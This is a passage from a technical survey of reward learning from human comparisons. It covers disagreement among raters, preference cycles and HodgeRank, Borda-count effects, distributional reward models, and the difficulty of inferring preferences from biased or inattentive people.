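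Pairs are sufficient if one person provides enough varied comparisons. But Chidambaram and colleagues point out that this takes at least as many comparisons as there are features, and a realistic reward model has a very large number of features.

### An even split on one question

Even for a single question, different preferences can produce the same choice frequencies. Suppose a developer asks many anonymous raters to choose between two replies, and they split 50–50. Perhaps every rater is wavering and would give a different answer on another day. Perhaps there are two camps that never change their minds. Or perhaps nobody prefers either reply, and people click at random because they can't skip the question. The developer should treat the disagreement as noise in the first case, give each camp its own reply in the second, and ask a better question in the third.

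Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out exactly what such data leave open. They let each rater have a stable type, and give every response a value of 1 for preferring the first reply, −1 for preferring the second and 0 for no strict preference. When the form forces a choice, a response of 0 becomes a fair coin toss. Let m be a rater's average response. Three quantities then describe the raters:

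- μ is the average of m over all raters, which measures the overall preference.
- τ is the variance of m between raters, which measures persistent disagreement.
- α is the share of responses with no strict preference.

The first reply wins with probability (1 + μ)/2, so anonymous choices determine μ. They are consistent with every τ and α that satisfy

0 ≤ α ≤ 1 − |μ| and 0 ≤ τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

The limits arise because a rater who often has no preference can't have an average response close to 1 or −1. If a rater has no preference with probability a, then |m| is at most 1 − a, and so is m². Averaging over raters gives both inequalities. Saravanan and colleagues also construct a population for every point in the region, so no method could narrow it without more assumptions or other data.

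For a 50–50 split, μ is 0 and the region is a triangle. Its corners are the three explanations above: wavering raters (τ = 0, α = 0), fixed camps (τ = 1, α = 0) and no preferences (τ = 0, α = 1). A 70–30 split rules out little, because it could come from two fixed camps or from 40% of people who prefer the first reply and 60% who have no preference. If two explanations predict the same split, any test a developer applies to anonymous choices must be wrong at least half the time under one of them.

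### Repeats and abstentions

Researchers can separate the explanations by asking some raters the same question twice and by letting people answer that they have no preference.

| Explanation of a 50–50 split | Raters who change their answer when asked again | Raters who abstain if they can |
|---|---|---|
| Wavering raters | 50% | 0% |
| Fixed camps | 0% | 0% |
| No preferences | 50% | 100% |

Neither change is enough alone. Repeats can't distinguish wavering raters from raters without preferences, and abstentions can't distinguish wavering raters from fixed camps. Saravanan and colleagues prove more generally that repeats determine τ, abstentions determine α, and only the two together determine both. The formula for τ is simple:

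τ = 2 · (rate at which two different raters disagree − rate at which one rater disagrees with herself).

For fixed camps, this is 2 · (0.5 − 0) = 1.

The formula assumes that raters consider the question afresh each time. If half of a group of wavering raters remembered their first answer and repeated it, only a quarter of the group would change their answers, and τ would appear to be 0.5 instead of 0. A developer could reduce this error by waiting longer before asking again.

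When forced to choose, people with no preference must also be equally likely to pick either reply. Suppose 40% of people have no preference and always click the reply on the left, while the rest split evenly. The left reply then wins 70% of the time, although neither is more popular. In that case, anonymous choices don't even determine μ. Showing the replies in random order would remove this bias.

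An option to abstain is ambiguous, because people may use it when two replies are equally good or when they can't compare them. Two separate buttons would distinguish these cases. Leaving such answers out of the data, as Christiano and colleagues did, discards the evidence about α.

Repeating one question doesn't solve Fishburn's problem, however. In both of his populations, people form two fixed camps when comparing a with b, and two when comparing c with d, so repeats would give τ = 1 for each question. They would show that personalisation is worthwhile, but not how people's answers to one question relate to their answers to the other. To learn that, the developer has to ask the same people different questions.

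Saravanan and colleagues tested their method on 360 simulated questions, with a third calling for each of three responses. The three groups had the same overall preferences, so they could not be distinguished using anonymous choices. Each question had 512 forced choices, plus up to 64 repeated pairs and 64 answers with an option to abstain. With repeats alone, the method identified persistent disagreements but confused missing preferences with noise. With abstentions alone, it identified missing preferences but confused persistent disagreement with noise. They report that the method reliably found the right response when it used both, but their text gives no accuracy figures.

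The result is close to a check of the algebra, because the experiment generated its data directly from the constructions in the proofs and fitted no reward model. Its method for anonymous choices was a fixed rule that always treated disagreement as noise, so it was right a third of the time by design. By a normal approximation, even with 64 repeated pairs, the method that uses them would wrongly find fixed camps in about one in seven of the questions where the disagreement was mostly noise. To get all 360 questions right with 95% confidence, the proven guarantee requires far more data, about 20,000 repeated pairs and 81,000 forced choices per question.

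### Why real annotators disagree

Real disagreements seem to have all of these sources. Saravanan and colleagues cite *Diverging Preferences* (2025), in which Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined preference datasets for language models. They found that disagreement often came from underspecified requests, the style of the replies or refusals to answer, and not only from annotators' errors. Treating every disagreement as noise would therefore discard information.

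But these causes don't correspond neatly to τ and α. Suppose someone asks for a paragraph about jaguars and gets one reply about the animal and another about the car. If some raters always think of the animal and others always think of the car, they would look like two fixed groups, with a high τ, even if they would all agree once they knew what the person meant. Saravanan and colleagues acknowledge that persistent disagreement can reflect different readings of a task as well as different values. The developer could check by specifying the animal in the request and asking the same raters again. If the two groups disappear, the raters had disagreed about what the request meant. When replies differ only in length, clarifying the request may not reduce disagreement, because some people want more detail than others.

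## Proofs about fitting one score per option

A reward model gives each reply only one score, so it can discard information contained in the comparisons. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model always produces a ranking, even when no set of scores describes people's answers well.

### Ties and cycles

Suppose people compare each pair of three replies, A, B and C, the same number of times. In one dataset, every pair splits 50–50. In another, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 80% of the time. Like the three cars earlier, all three replies get the same score in both datasets, so the fitted model predicts 50% for every pair. That matches the first dataset but is off by 30 percentage points for every pair in the second.

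*Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) describes two sources of cycles. One, which May pointed out in 1954, is that a person may judge options by several features. Suppose the replies have these ratings:

| Reply | Accuracy | Brevity | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

If Ines prefers whichever reply is better on two of the three features, she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The other source of such cycles is pooling the preferences of people who each have a consistent ranking. If a third of people care only about accuracy, a third only about brevity and a third only about tone, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

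However, pooling alone cannot produce the 80% cycle. A consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three majority preferences, so if everyone's ranking were consistent, the three winning percentages would add up to at most 200%. They add up to 240%, so some people must have cyclic preferences of their own.

Apparent cycles can also be noise. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests this explanation on choices made by language models. If the choices came from a single score per option plus noise, then whenever A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A's win rate against C should be at least as high as the larger of the other two win rates. The models' choices broke this condition more than noise could explain, for every combination of model and dataset (p < 0.01). But the condition can fail without a cycle, for example if A beats B 80% of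 the time, B beats C 80% of the time, and A beats C only 60% of the time.

### Separating the scores from the cycles

Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, showed how to measure what the scores leave out. Their method is known as HodgeRank. One version starts by converting the result for each pair into log-odds:

Y(A, B) = log(P(A over B) / P(B over A)).

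Under the Bradley–Terry model, Y(A, B) is the difference between two scores, r(A) − r(B). These differences cancel around a triangle, so any set of scores implies

Y(A, B) + Y(B, C) + Y(C, A) = 0.

Jiang and colleagues call the sum on the left the curl. It is zero when every pair splits 50–50. In the 80% cycle, each term is log 4, or 1.39, and the curl is 4.16. The curl therefore distinguishes the two datasets, although their Bradley–Terry scores are identical.

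Most data lie in between. Suppose A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, but A and C tie. The curl is 2.77. If we subtract a third of it from each of the three pairs, scores can fit the remainder exactly.

| Pair | Log-odds | Part that scores express | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.39 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| B over C | 1.39 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| C over A | 0 | −0.92 | 0.92 |

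The scores are 0.46 for A, 0 for B and −0.46 for C. They predict that A beats C 72% of the time, although the two tie. The part that the scores fit and the cyclic part are orthogonal, so their squared sizes add up to the squared size of the whole, and the cyclic part accounts for two thirds of that total. Jiang and colleagues propose reporting the size of the cyclic part alongside every ranking, as a certificate of its reliability. Ordinary least squares is enough to compute it.

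With more options, the split also shows where a ranking fails. Jiang and colleagues imagine gourmets whose combined preferences form one cycle among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, and another among caviar, foie gras and truffles, but who nearly all prefer the second group to the first. The ranking is then reliable between the groups but not within them. When some pairs are missing, there can also be cycles that don't pass through any triangle. If people compare four replies only in a ring (A with B, B with C, C with D, and D with A), each reply may beat the next, but there is no triangle to check. HodgeRank puts these longer cycles in a separate component, called the harmonic part.

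### Majorities and strong preferences

A score can lose the strength of people's preferences as well as cycles. Suppose 51% of people prefer A to B by 1 unit, and 49% prefer B to A by 10 units. If everyone votes without error, A wins 51% of the time and gets the higher score. But B is worth 0.49 · 10 − 0.51 · 1 = 4.39 units more on average, assuming one person's units are comparable with another's.

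*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyses standard training on data with hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's answers but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is. It proves that if people compare all pairs equally often, the learned scores rank the options as the Borda count voting rule would, by the average probability that each option beats another.

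We can see why from the condition for the best fit, which is that every option's predicted wins match its actual wins:

sum over b of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))) = sum over b of P(a over b).

Both sums include the comparison of a with itself, which counts as half a win. The left side increases with r(a), so an option that wins more often must have a higher score.

The Borda count is also an option's average percentile in people's own rankings. If Ines thinks A is slightly worse than everything else and Omar thinks it would be a disaster, their rankings lower A's count equally. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises college applicants. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about grants for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less, although they matter enormously to a minority. The researchers add that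 muting extreme preferences can be an advantage, because it could be dangerous to cater to whoever feels most strongly.

The scores and the average utilities give the same order under some conditions, for example if, roughly, people's deviations from the average are independent between options and equally distributed for each. But no algorithm can always recover the order of the average utilities from error-free votes. In the example above, suppose the 49% preferred B by only 0.1 units. The votes would be the same, but A would be better on average. Any algorithm must give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them.

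The Borda count also depends on which other options people see. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two equally common types of people whose mistakes follow a logistic model.

| Reply | First type | Second type | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| B | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 |

When A and B are equally common in the dataset, B gets the highest score if C makes up 2% of the replies, but A does if C makes up 4%. A beats C 57% of the time and B beats C only 52% of the time, so extra comparisons with C help A more. Nobody's opinion of A or B has changed, and unlimited data would not remove the effect.

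### Learning a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose training the model to output a distribution of scores for each reply. One version outputs a mean and a standard deviation, using the same formula that Fang and colleagues later analysed. Another assigns probabilities to a fixed list of possible scores. The spread represents hidden context rather than a shortage of data, so it may remain as the data grow.

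The researchers tested this on a dataset in which annotators had judged some pairs of replies by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The reward model was not given the criterion for each pair. Using prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply, they then counted how often the reward model scored the harmful reply above a safe one.

| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful reply | Accuracy on helpfulness |
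|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, using the 1st percentile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed list of scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, using the 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from ranking replies by the 1st percentile of their score distributions, which penalises a reply that does well on one criterion and badly on the other. Learning distributions did not help by itself, since ranking replies by their average scores gave worse results than using a single score. The penalty is appropriate for a reply that is helpful but harmful, but elsewhere it would apply to any reply that divides opinion, such as a short one when people disagree about length. The experiment tested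 only the reward models, not chatbots trained with them.

The distributions did show the mixture of criteria. In the version with a mean and a standard deviation, the replies themselves explained 89% of the variation for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined.

Separate distributions still omit how each person's scores for different replies are related. Suppose half of the people score A at 1 and the rest score it at 0, and the same is true of B. Letting everyone choose between A and B pleases half of them if the same people like both replies, but all of them if each person likes exactly one. In both cases, the two distributions are the same and A beats B half the time, provided indifferent people choose at random. A joint distribution would show the difference, but learning one requires more than pooled votes, because different populations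 can produce the same choice frequencies.

### Recovering the average reward

If a developer has to use one policy for everyone, a natural aim is to maximise the average of people's rewards. Shirali and colleagues argue for this aim from the fact that comparisons determine each person's reward only up to an added constant. Under mild conditions, only weighted sums of the rewards rank the replies the same way whatever the constants are. Maximising the reward of the worst-off person fails this requirement, because adding 10 to all of Ines's scores could change who is worst off. Equal weights are the obvious choice among weighted sums, and they rank replies by their average reward.

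However, they prove that anonymous comparisons cannot determine the order of the average rewards, even if people's mistakes reveal the strength of their preferences. Suppose 70% of people prefer A by 1 unit, 30% prefer B by 10 units, and everyone makes logistic mistakes. A wins 51.2% of comparisons, as it would if everyone preferred A by 0.05 units. But B's average reward is 2.3 units higher in the first population, while A's is higher in the second.

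Knowing which answers came from the same person helps. If m is the average difference in reward between two replies, v is its variance across people and σ is the logistic function, then

P(A over B) ≈ σ(m) + ½ · σ″(m) · v.

Standard training in effect ignores the second term. The usual kinds of estimator cannot recover v from anonymous data, but Shirali and colleagues estimate it by pairing each comparison with another by the same person. This corrects only the largest part of the error.

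An exact method needs an answer from every type of person on every pair. It relies on the cases in which they all agree. Suppose Ines prefers A by 1 and Omar prefers B by 3. For each of them, the odds of choosing A are the exponential of the difference in reward, so

P(both choose A) / P(both choose B) = exp(1) · exp(−3) = exp(−2).

The logarithm is −2, which is the sum of their differences, so the average difference is −1. But Ines and Omar agree only 29% of the time, so the method discards most of their answers. Unanimity is even rarer with more types. Shirali and colleagues prove that a method that trains the policy directly on such data cannot use the non-unanimous answers and still be sure of finding the best policy. To use them, the developer has to train a separate reward model for each type, which costs more.

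Even exact recovery cannot distinguish strong preferences from careful answers. If Omar feels no more strongly than Ines but makes fewer mistakes, the average gives his preferences more weight.

### The sign estimator

The impossibility result applies to a fixed list of replies. Varying the replies can reveal more. Suppose the 70% and the 30% above disagree about length, and their rewards are proportional to it. If we make the difference in length a tenth as large, the preferences shrink to 0.1 and 1 units, and A wins only 45% of the time. When two replies are almost the same, how often each wins depends mainly on the average preference. But each also wins close to 50% of the time, so it takes many answers to detect which one wins more often.

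In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) take a different approach that works with anonymous comparisons. They assume that each person's reward is a weighted sum of features. They first show that if the differences between replies are normally distributed, standard training recovers a distorted average of people's weights, in which each person counts in proportion to the variance of their answers. People with strong preferences count for less because their answers are predictable.

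Their alternative is to choose the scores that agree with as many individual answers as possible, regardless of how large the gaps between scores are. If reply A beats reply B in more than half of their comparisons, that favours scoring A higher, whether A wins 51% or 99% of them. This recovers the order of the average rewards if people's deviations from the average are symmetric. When A and B have the same average reward, symmetry means that for everyone who prefers A by some amount, someone else prefers B by the same amount, so each reply wins half the time. Raising A's average reward then pushes its share of wins above half.

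For general utilities, Aouad and colleagues assume that the deviations are symmetric for each option separately. The proof needs a slightly stronger assumption. Suppose A and B have the same average, and three equally common types deviate from it as follows.

| Type | Deviation for A | Deviation for B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| Second | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Third | 1 | 0 | 1 |

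The deviations for each reply are −1, 0 and 1, which are symmetric. But two of the three types prefer A, and with logistic mistakes A wins 53% of the time. A could therefore have a slightly lower average than B and still win more often. The proof works if the differences between options are also symmetric. Aouad and colleagues guarantee this for weighted sums of features by assuming that the whole list of weights is symmetric.

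The method cannot help in the example with 70% and 30%, which is far from symmetric, and would put A first, as standard training does. It also learns slowly. Its error shrinks in proportion to one over the cube root of the number of answers, so halving the error takes about eight times as many answers.

Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people. They asked a language model to predict, from each person's survey answers, how that person would compare 43,834 pairs of replies, then fitted a list of weights to each person's predicted preferences. The sign estimator reduced the angle between the learned weights and the true average from 63° to 41°, and the share of wrongly ranked pairs from about 12% to 8%. The simulated people did not satisfy the symmetry assumption, so the method tolerates at least some departures from it. It also did better than a method that sorted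 people into two, three or five types using records of who gave which answers. The summary of a later version of *The Sign Estimator* also reports more accurate predictions on real human feedback.

### Attributes that matter together

Separate scores can lose interactions within a single option for the same reason that separate distributions lose connections between people. Suppose a hotel assigns Ines a room by tossing a coin. In the first gamble, she gets either a quiet room with a balcony or a noisy room without one. In the second, she gets either a quiet room without a balcony or a noisy room with one. If we write each room as (quiet, balcony), with 1 for having the attribute and 0 for lacking it, the first gamble is between (1, 1) and (0, 0), and the second is between (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both gambles give her quiet half the time and a balcony half the time, so their marginals are the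 same.

If her utility is a sum of one score for the balcony and one for the quiet, she must be indifferent between the gambles. If her utility is instead the product of the two scores, the first gamble is worth 1/2 and the second is worth nothing. Peter Fishburn showed in the 1960s that a person who maximises expected utility has an additive utility function if and only if they are indifferent between any two gambles with the same marginals.

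Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, a textbook from 1976, uses a weaker condition called utility independence. It requires only that a person's preferences among gambles on one attribute stay the same whatever the fixed level of the other attribute. If this holds in both directions, and u₁ and u₂ are the utilities of the two attributes on a scale from 0 to 1, the overall utility is

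u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₁u₂.

The last coefficient measures the interaction. Suppose Ines's coefficients are 0.1 for a balcony, 0.5 for quiet and 0.4 for the interaction. The first gamble is then worth 0.5 to her and the second 0.3. The table compares her utilities with the additive scores that fit them best.

| Room | Ines's utility | Additive score |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet, with a balcony | 1 | 0.9 |
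| Quiet, without a balcony | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Noisy, with a balcony | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Noisy, without a balcony | 0 | −0.1 |

The additive scores rank all four rooms correctly, so a test that checked only rankings would find no error. But they add 0.3 for a balcony in any room, though a balcony is worth 0.5 to Ines in a quiet room and 0.1 in a noisy one. A hotel that used these scores might charge her too much for a balcony over a busy road.

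Giving each complete room its own score would preserve the interaction, but ten attributes with two levels each would require 1,024 scores. Reward learning usually makes a similar assumption about time by adding up rewards from separate steps. A person who wants one good day to make up for one bad day cares about the combination, which a sum of separate daily rewards cannot express.

Comparisons can also reveal several scores per option if people can say that they cannot choose. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let people answer that one option is better, that the two are equivalent, or that they are incomparable. Their model makes "incomparable" more likely when each option is better on a different objective, so this answer is evidence of a conflict between objectives. For example, with two objectives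 and suitable settings, the model predicts that a person finds two driving styles incomparable 94% of the time if one is 3 units faster and the other 3 units safer, and chooses the better style 84% of the time if it is 3 units better on both counts. Fitting is harder, however, because the loss is no longer convex and an algorithm can get stuck at a poor solution.

### Richer representations

In practice, a reward model does not store a separate score for each reply. A neural network turns the reply into a list of features and calculates the score from them, so replies with the same features get the same score. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, study how the choice of features affects the fit. Let p be the true frequency with which people prefer one reply to another, and let p̃ be its average over all the pairs that the features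 cannot tell apart. If q is the model's prediction, its loss beyond the minimum possible is

E[KL(p ‖ p̃)] + E[KL(p̃ ‖ q)],

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one probability predicts another. The first term is the cost of merging different replies. The second is the cost of fitting scores to what remains. They prove a lower bound on the second term that grows with the square of the curl.

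In the 80% cycle, suppose the features cannot distinguish A from C. A beats B 80% of the time and C beats B 20% of the time, so the average is 50%, which equal scores fit perfectly. The first term is then 0.19 per comparison and the second is zero. If the features distinguish all three replies, the first term is zero, but the second is 0.19 because the scores cannot represent the cycle.

In this example, the total loss is the same with the richer features as with the coarser ones. In general, if the richer features preserve every distinction that the coarser ones make, the best achievable loss cannot rise, because the old scores are still available. Dong and colleagues conclude that richer features involve a trade-off and that a representation of intermediate size can be best. Their lower bounds on the two terms move in opposite directions, but this doesn't prove that the best total loss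 has a minimum at an intermediate size.

In their experiments on ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and comparisons of chatbot replies, the total loss was often lowest at an intermediate size. That must have another cause, such as training that stopped before the best fit, or larger sets of features that did not preserve all the earlier distinctions. In the tests of direct preference optimisation, the researchers averaged a fixed policy's scores within each group of replies without refitting the policy. With limited data, richer features can also lead to overfitting, but that problem is separate from cycles. Coarser features would make the cycle harder to see without improving the model's predictions.

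### Acting on one score

The main argument for a single score is that a system has to act, and a score always gives it a way to choose. A chatbot, for example, must send some reply even if people's preferences form a cycle. If the preferences do come from one score, fitting a single score loses no information about them. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* notes that preferences come from one score only if their margins add up, so that the margin of A over C is the margin of A over B plus the margin of B over C. When they do, the policy that does best in comparisons also has the highest average reward.

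Fitting one score per reply also makes better use of limited data. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) compares this approach with a model that estimates every pair separately, using an example where true scores exist. There are ten replies and 20 answers per pair. The separate model estimates each pair's frequency from only those 20 answers, with a typical error of up to 11 percentage points, while each reply's score draws on 180 answers across nine pairs. The separate model is more flexible but can therefore contain larger errors, which a system may exploit when it searches for the model's highest-rated reply.

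But choosing an action does not require a ranking. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models that give each reply a list of numbers and can represent cycles. With two numbers per reply, for instance, the log-odds that reply i beats reply j could be xᵢyⱼ − yᵢxⱼ. If three replies are spaced evenly around a circle, each beats the next. These preferences define a game in which two players each pick a reply, and the player whose reply people prefer wins. In the 80% cycle, the best strategy is to pick each reply a third of the time, which wins half the time against any opponent.

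Equal scores don't lead to this strategy under the usual training objective, because they leave the reference model unchanged. If that model gives A 90% of the time and B and C 5% each, it will still do so after training, and people would prefer C to its output 76% of the time.

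## Proofs about people who choose imperfectly

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) uses an example to show how a wrong model of people's choices leads to wrong conclusions about what they want. A student starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. Most people would say that the student underestimated the work. An observer who assumes the student plans well might instead conclude that the student wanted to finish late. One who assumes the student is short-sighted might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night, and a machine acting on that conclusion might delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

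The earlier proofs mostly assumed that the observer knows how a person turns preferences into choices, including how noisy the choices are. An observer without this knowledge can infer much less about the person's preferences from their behaviour.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a combination of a reward and a planner. A planner is a rule that takes any reward and returns a policy, so it contains all of the person's skills, biases and mistakes. If p is the planner, R the reward and π the observed policy, the pair (p, R) fits the behaviour when

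p(R) = π.

The proof assumes that the observer already knows the environment and the complete policy π, so there is nothing more to learn by watching. Every reward R still fits, because it can be paired with a planner p that returns π whatever reward it receives. Adding environments can determine the reward of an expert whose decision rule is known, but it need not help here, because an arbitrary planner can behave differently in each one.

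Three extreme pairs fit any policy, including the student's.

| Planner | Reward | What the pair implies about the student |
|---|---|---|
| Returns the observed policy for every reward | 0 for everything | Wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the student does, 0 for anything else | Wants to do exactly what they do |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the student does, 0 for anything else | Always does what they least want |

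The last two are a perfect maximiser of a reward and a perfect minimiser of its negative. The same reversal works for any planner p and reward R that together produce π. Let −p be the planner that treats each reward as p would treat its negative. Then −p applied to −R gives p(R), which is π. So for every explanation of someone's behaviour, there is another that fits equally well and reverses all of their preferences.

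A machine can't protect itself from this ambiguity by acting cautiously. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues (2017) that for every policy, there is some reward under which its regret is at least half the greatest possible. A reward R and its reverse, −R, show why. Suppose returns under R range from 0 to 10, and the machine's policy earns 7. If R is right, its regret is 3. If −R is right, it earns −7 when it could have earned 0, so its regret is 7. The two regrets add up to 10 for any policy, so one of them must be at least 5.

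### Preferring simple explanations

The extreme pairs seem contrived, so an obvious remedy is to prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. They then argue that this preference doesn't exclude the extreme pairs:

- A very short program turns any pair that fits into the policy, by applying the planner to the reward.
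- Another very short program turns the policy into any of the extreme pairs. For example, it can define a reward of 1 for the action that the policy takes and 0 for all others, and add an instruction to take the action with the highest reward.
- Adding these programs to the simplest pair that fits therefore produces each extreme pair. If the additions take at most c bits, each extreme pair is within c bits of the simplest.

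Reversing a pair takes only two changes of sign, so (−p, −R) is also about as simple as (p, R).

This argument works only if the programming language can express these operations briefly. It would fail in a language designed so that the single character 0 stands for the sensible explanation of the student and every other explanation takes millions of characters. Armstrong and Mindermann limit their claim to "reasonable" languages and acknowledge that defining these is an open problem.

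Even in a reasonable language, the proof doesn't show that simplicity favours the wrong pairs. A simplicity prior usually halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit. An extreme pair could be up to c bits longer than the sensible one, which would make the sensible pair up to 2ᶜ times as probable, or 8 times if c is 3 and about a million times if c is 20.

To show that the sensible pair loses, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the claim that this pair is much more complex than the policy alone, which they call a conjecture and argue for informally. A sensible pair must specify how strong each bias is, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is smaller for wine. It also depends on judgements about rationality that vary between people. In Slovic and Tversky's study of Allais's paradox, participants disagreed about which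 choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

The shortest description of human behaviour may itself consist of a reward and a biased planner. If so, the sensible pair would be hardly more complex than the policy, and the conjecture would be false. But the reversed pair would still be almost as simple as the sensible one, since "maximise" is about as long as "minimise", and changing the signs in a list of rewards hardly changes its length. So the claim that simplicity can't be used to reliably distinguish a person's reward from its negative is better supported than the claim that the extreme pairs are simpler.

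Armstrong and Mindermann also consider other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude the extreme pairs. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone or the reward alone doesn't exclude them either, because each pair has one trivial part. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex excludes all three extreme pairs, but it allows mixtures that use one of them in some states and another in the rest.

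*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about the paper, points out that in physics, the relative probability of two theories doesn't matter if they always make the same predictions. The pairs that fit the student also make the same predictions, but a machine that tried to give the student what they wanted would help them meet the deadline under one pair and miss it under another.

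### Attention and defaults

A much less arbitrary planner can still leave the direction of a preference open. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models a person comparing two replies, A and B, with the formula

log-odds of choosing A = default + attention × (reward of A − reward of B).

The rewards are what the person would assign after considering all the relevant information. Attention is zero or more and can differ between pairs of replies. The default covers anything else that influences the answer, such as the order of the replies or a familiar format. The formula is a simplification inspired by rational inattention, an economic theory in which people limit their attention because it takes effort.

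Suppose people choose A 75% of the time. The log-odds are then log(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1, and all of these explanations fit:

| Reward of A minus reward of B | Attention | Default |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| 11 | 0.1 | 0 |

In the second explanation, B is the better reply, and A might be fluent but contain an error that people rarely notice. Xing proves that for any rewards and any levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the data exactly, so we can't learn which reply is better by collecting more choices of the same kind.

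If the defaults are known to be zero, the majority always favours the better reply, because attention can't be negative. However, the size of the difference remains unknown. An even split could mean that two replies are equally good, or that people completely missed a large difference between them.

Uneven attention can also make an algorithm rank replies wrongly even when most people prefer the better reply in every pair. In one of Xing's examples, replies A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. A beats B 60% of the time and beats C 60% of the time, but B beats C 88% of the time because people compare those two more attentively. If each pair is compared equally often, B wins 64% of its comparisons and A wins 60%, so a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the data ranks B first.

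Low attention makes learning slower too. Suppose a developer knows that there is no default and that two replies differ by 1, and wants to identify the better one with at most a 5% chance of error. Xing's lower bound on the number of answers needed is 4 if attention is 1 and 325 if it is 0.1.

Xing proposes separating these explanations by recording how long people take to answer and where they look. The evidence comes from an experiment by Tavares and colleagues, in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters knew the true difference between the bars' distances from the target each time. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Xing estimates that one response time carried 0.035 bits of information about the size of this difference, while one choice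 carried 0.0001 bits. Looking at a bar for an extra second was associated with a rise of 0.91 in the log-odds of choosing it, which resembles a default. But people may also look longer at a bar because they are about to choose it.

These measurements may not settle the 75% case. The experiment varied the difference between the bars, but not how easy it was to notice a difference of a given size. So it doesn't show whether someone who overlooks a serious error answers slowly, as if the replies were tied, or quickly, as if one were obviously better.

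Changing the conditions would test the explanations more directly. Suppose the default of 1.2 arises because A comes first. If B comes first instead, the log-odds of choosing A become −1.2 − 0.1 = −1.3, and A's share falls to 21%. Under the first explanation, it stays at 75%. If the default came from a preference for fluent writing, swapping the order wouldn't change it, so the developer would have to raise attention, for instance by giving people more time or pointing out possible errors. If attention rose to 2 and the default stayed the same, A's share would rise to 90% under the first explanation and fall to 31% under the second.

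Xing also looked for signs of uneven attention in votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare replies from two language models. Uneven attention usually produces a cyclic component in the log-odds. In 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models, this component made up 4.2% of the total squared size, against an average of 2.5% in simulations with noise alone (p = 0.008). However, pooling votes from many people and prompts can also produce cycles. The evidence also weakened to p = 0.06 when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side.

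### Experts of unknown reliability

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, study a planner with only one unknown number per person. They assume that several experts judge by the same reward, but each has a trust value α that stays the same for all comparisons:

P(expert prefers x to y) = σ(α · (R(x) − R(y))),

where σ is the logistic function. A positive α describes a reliable expert, zero describes one who answers at random, and a negative α describes one who systematically gives the wrong answer.

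If the comparisons connect all the options, and the experts have enough comparisons in common, unlimited data determine the reward up to an added constant and a scale factor, which can be negative. Suppose x is better than y by 1, two experts have a trust value of 1, and a third has a trust value of −1. The first two choose x 73% of the time, and the third chooses it 27% of the time. These percentages would be the same if y were better by 1 and all three trust values had the opposite sign.

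The training procedure therefore has to break the tie. Hosseini and colleagues start with a reward of zero for everything and equal trust in every expert, so that early training follows the majority. In simulations with 200 runs for each group, they compared this with starting from a large random reward.

| Group of experts | Correct sign, starting from zero | Correct sign, starting from a random reward |
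|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

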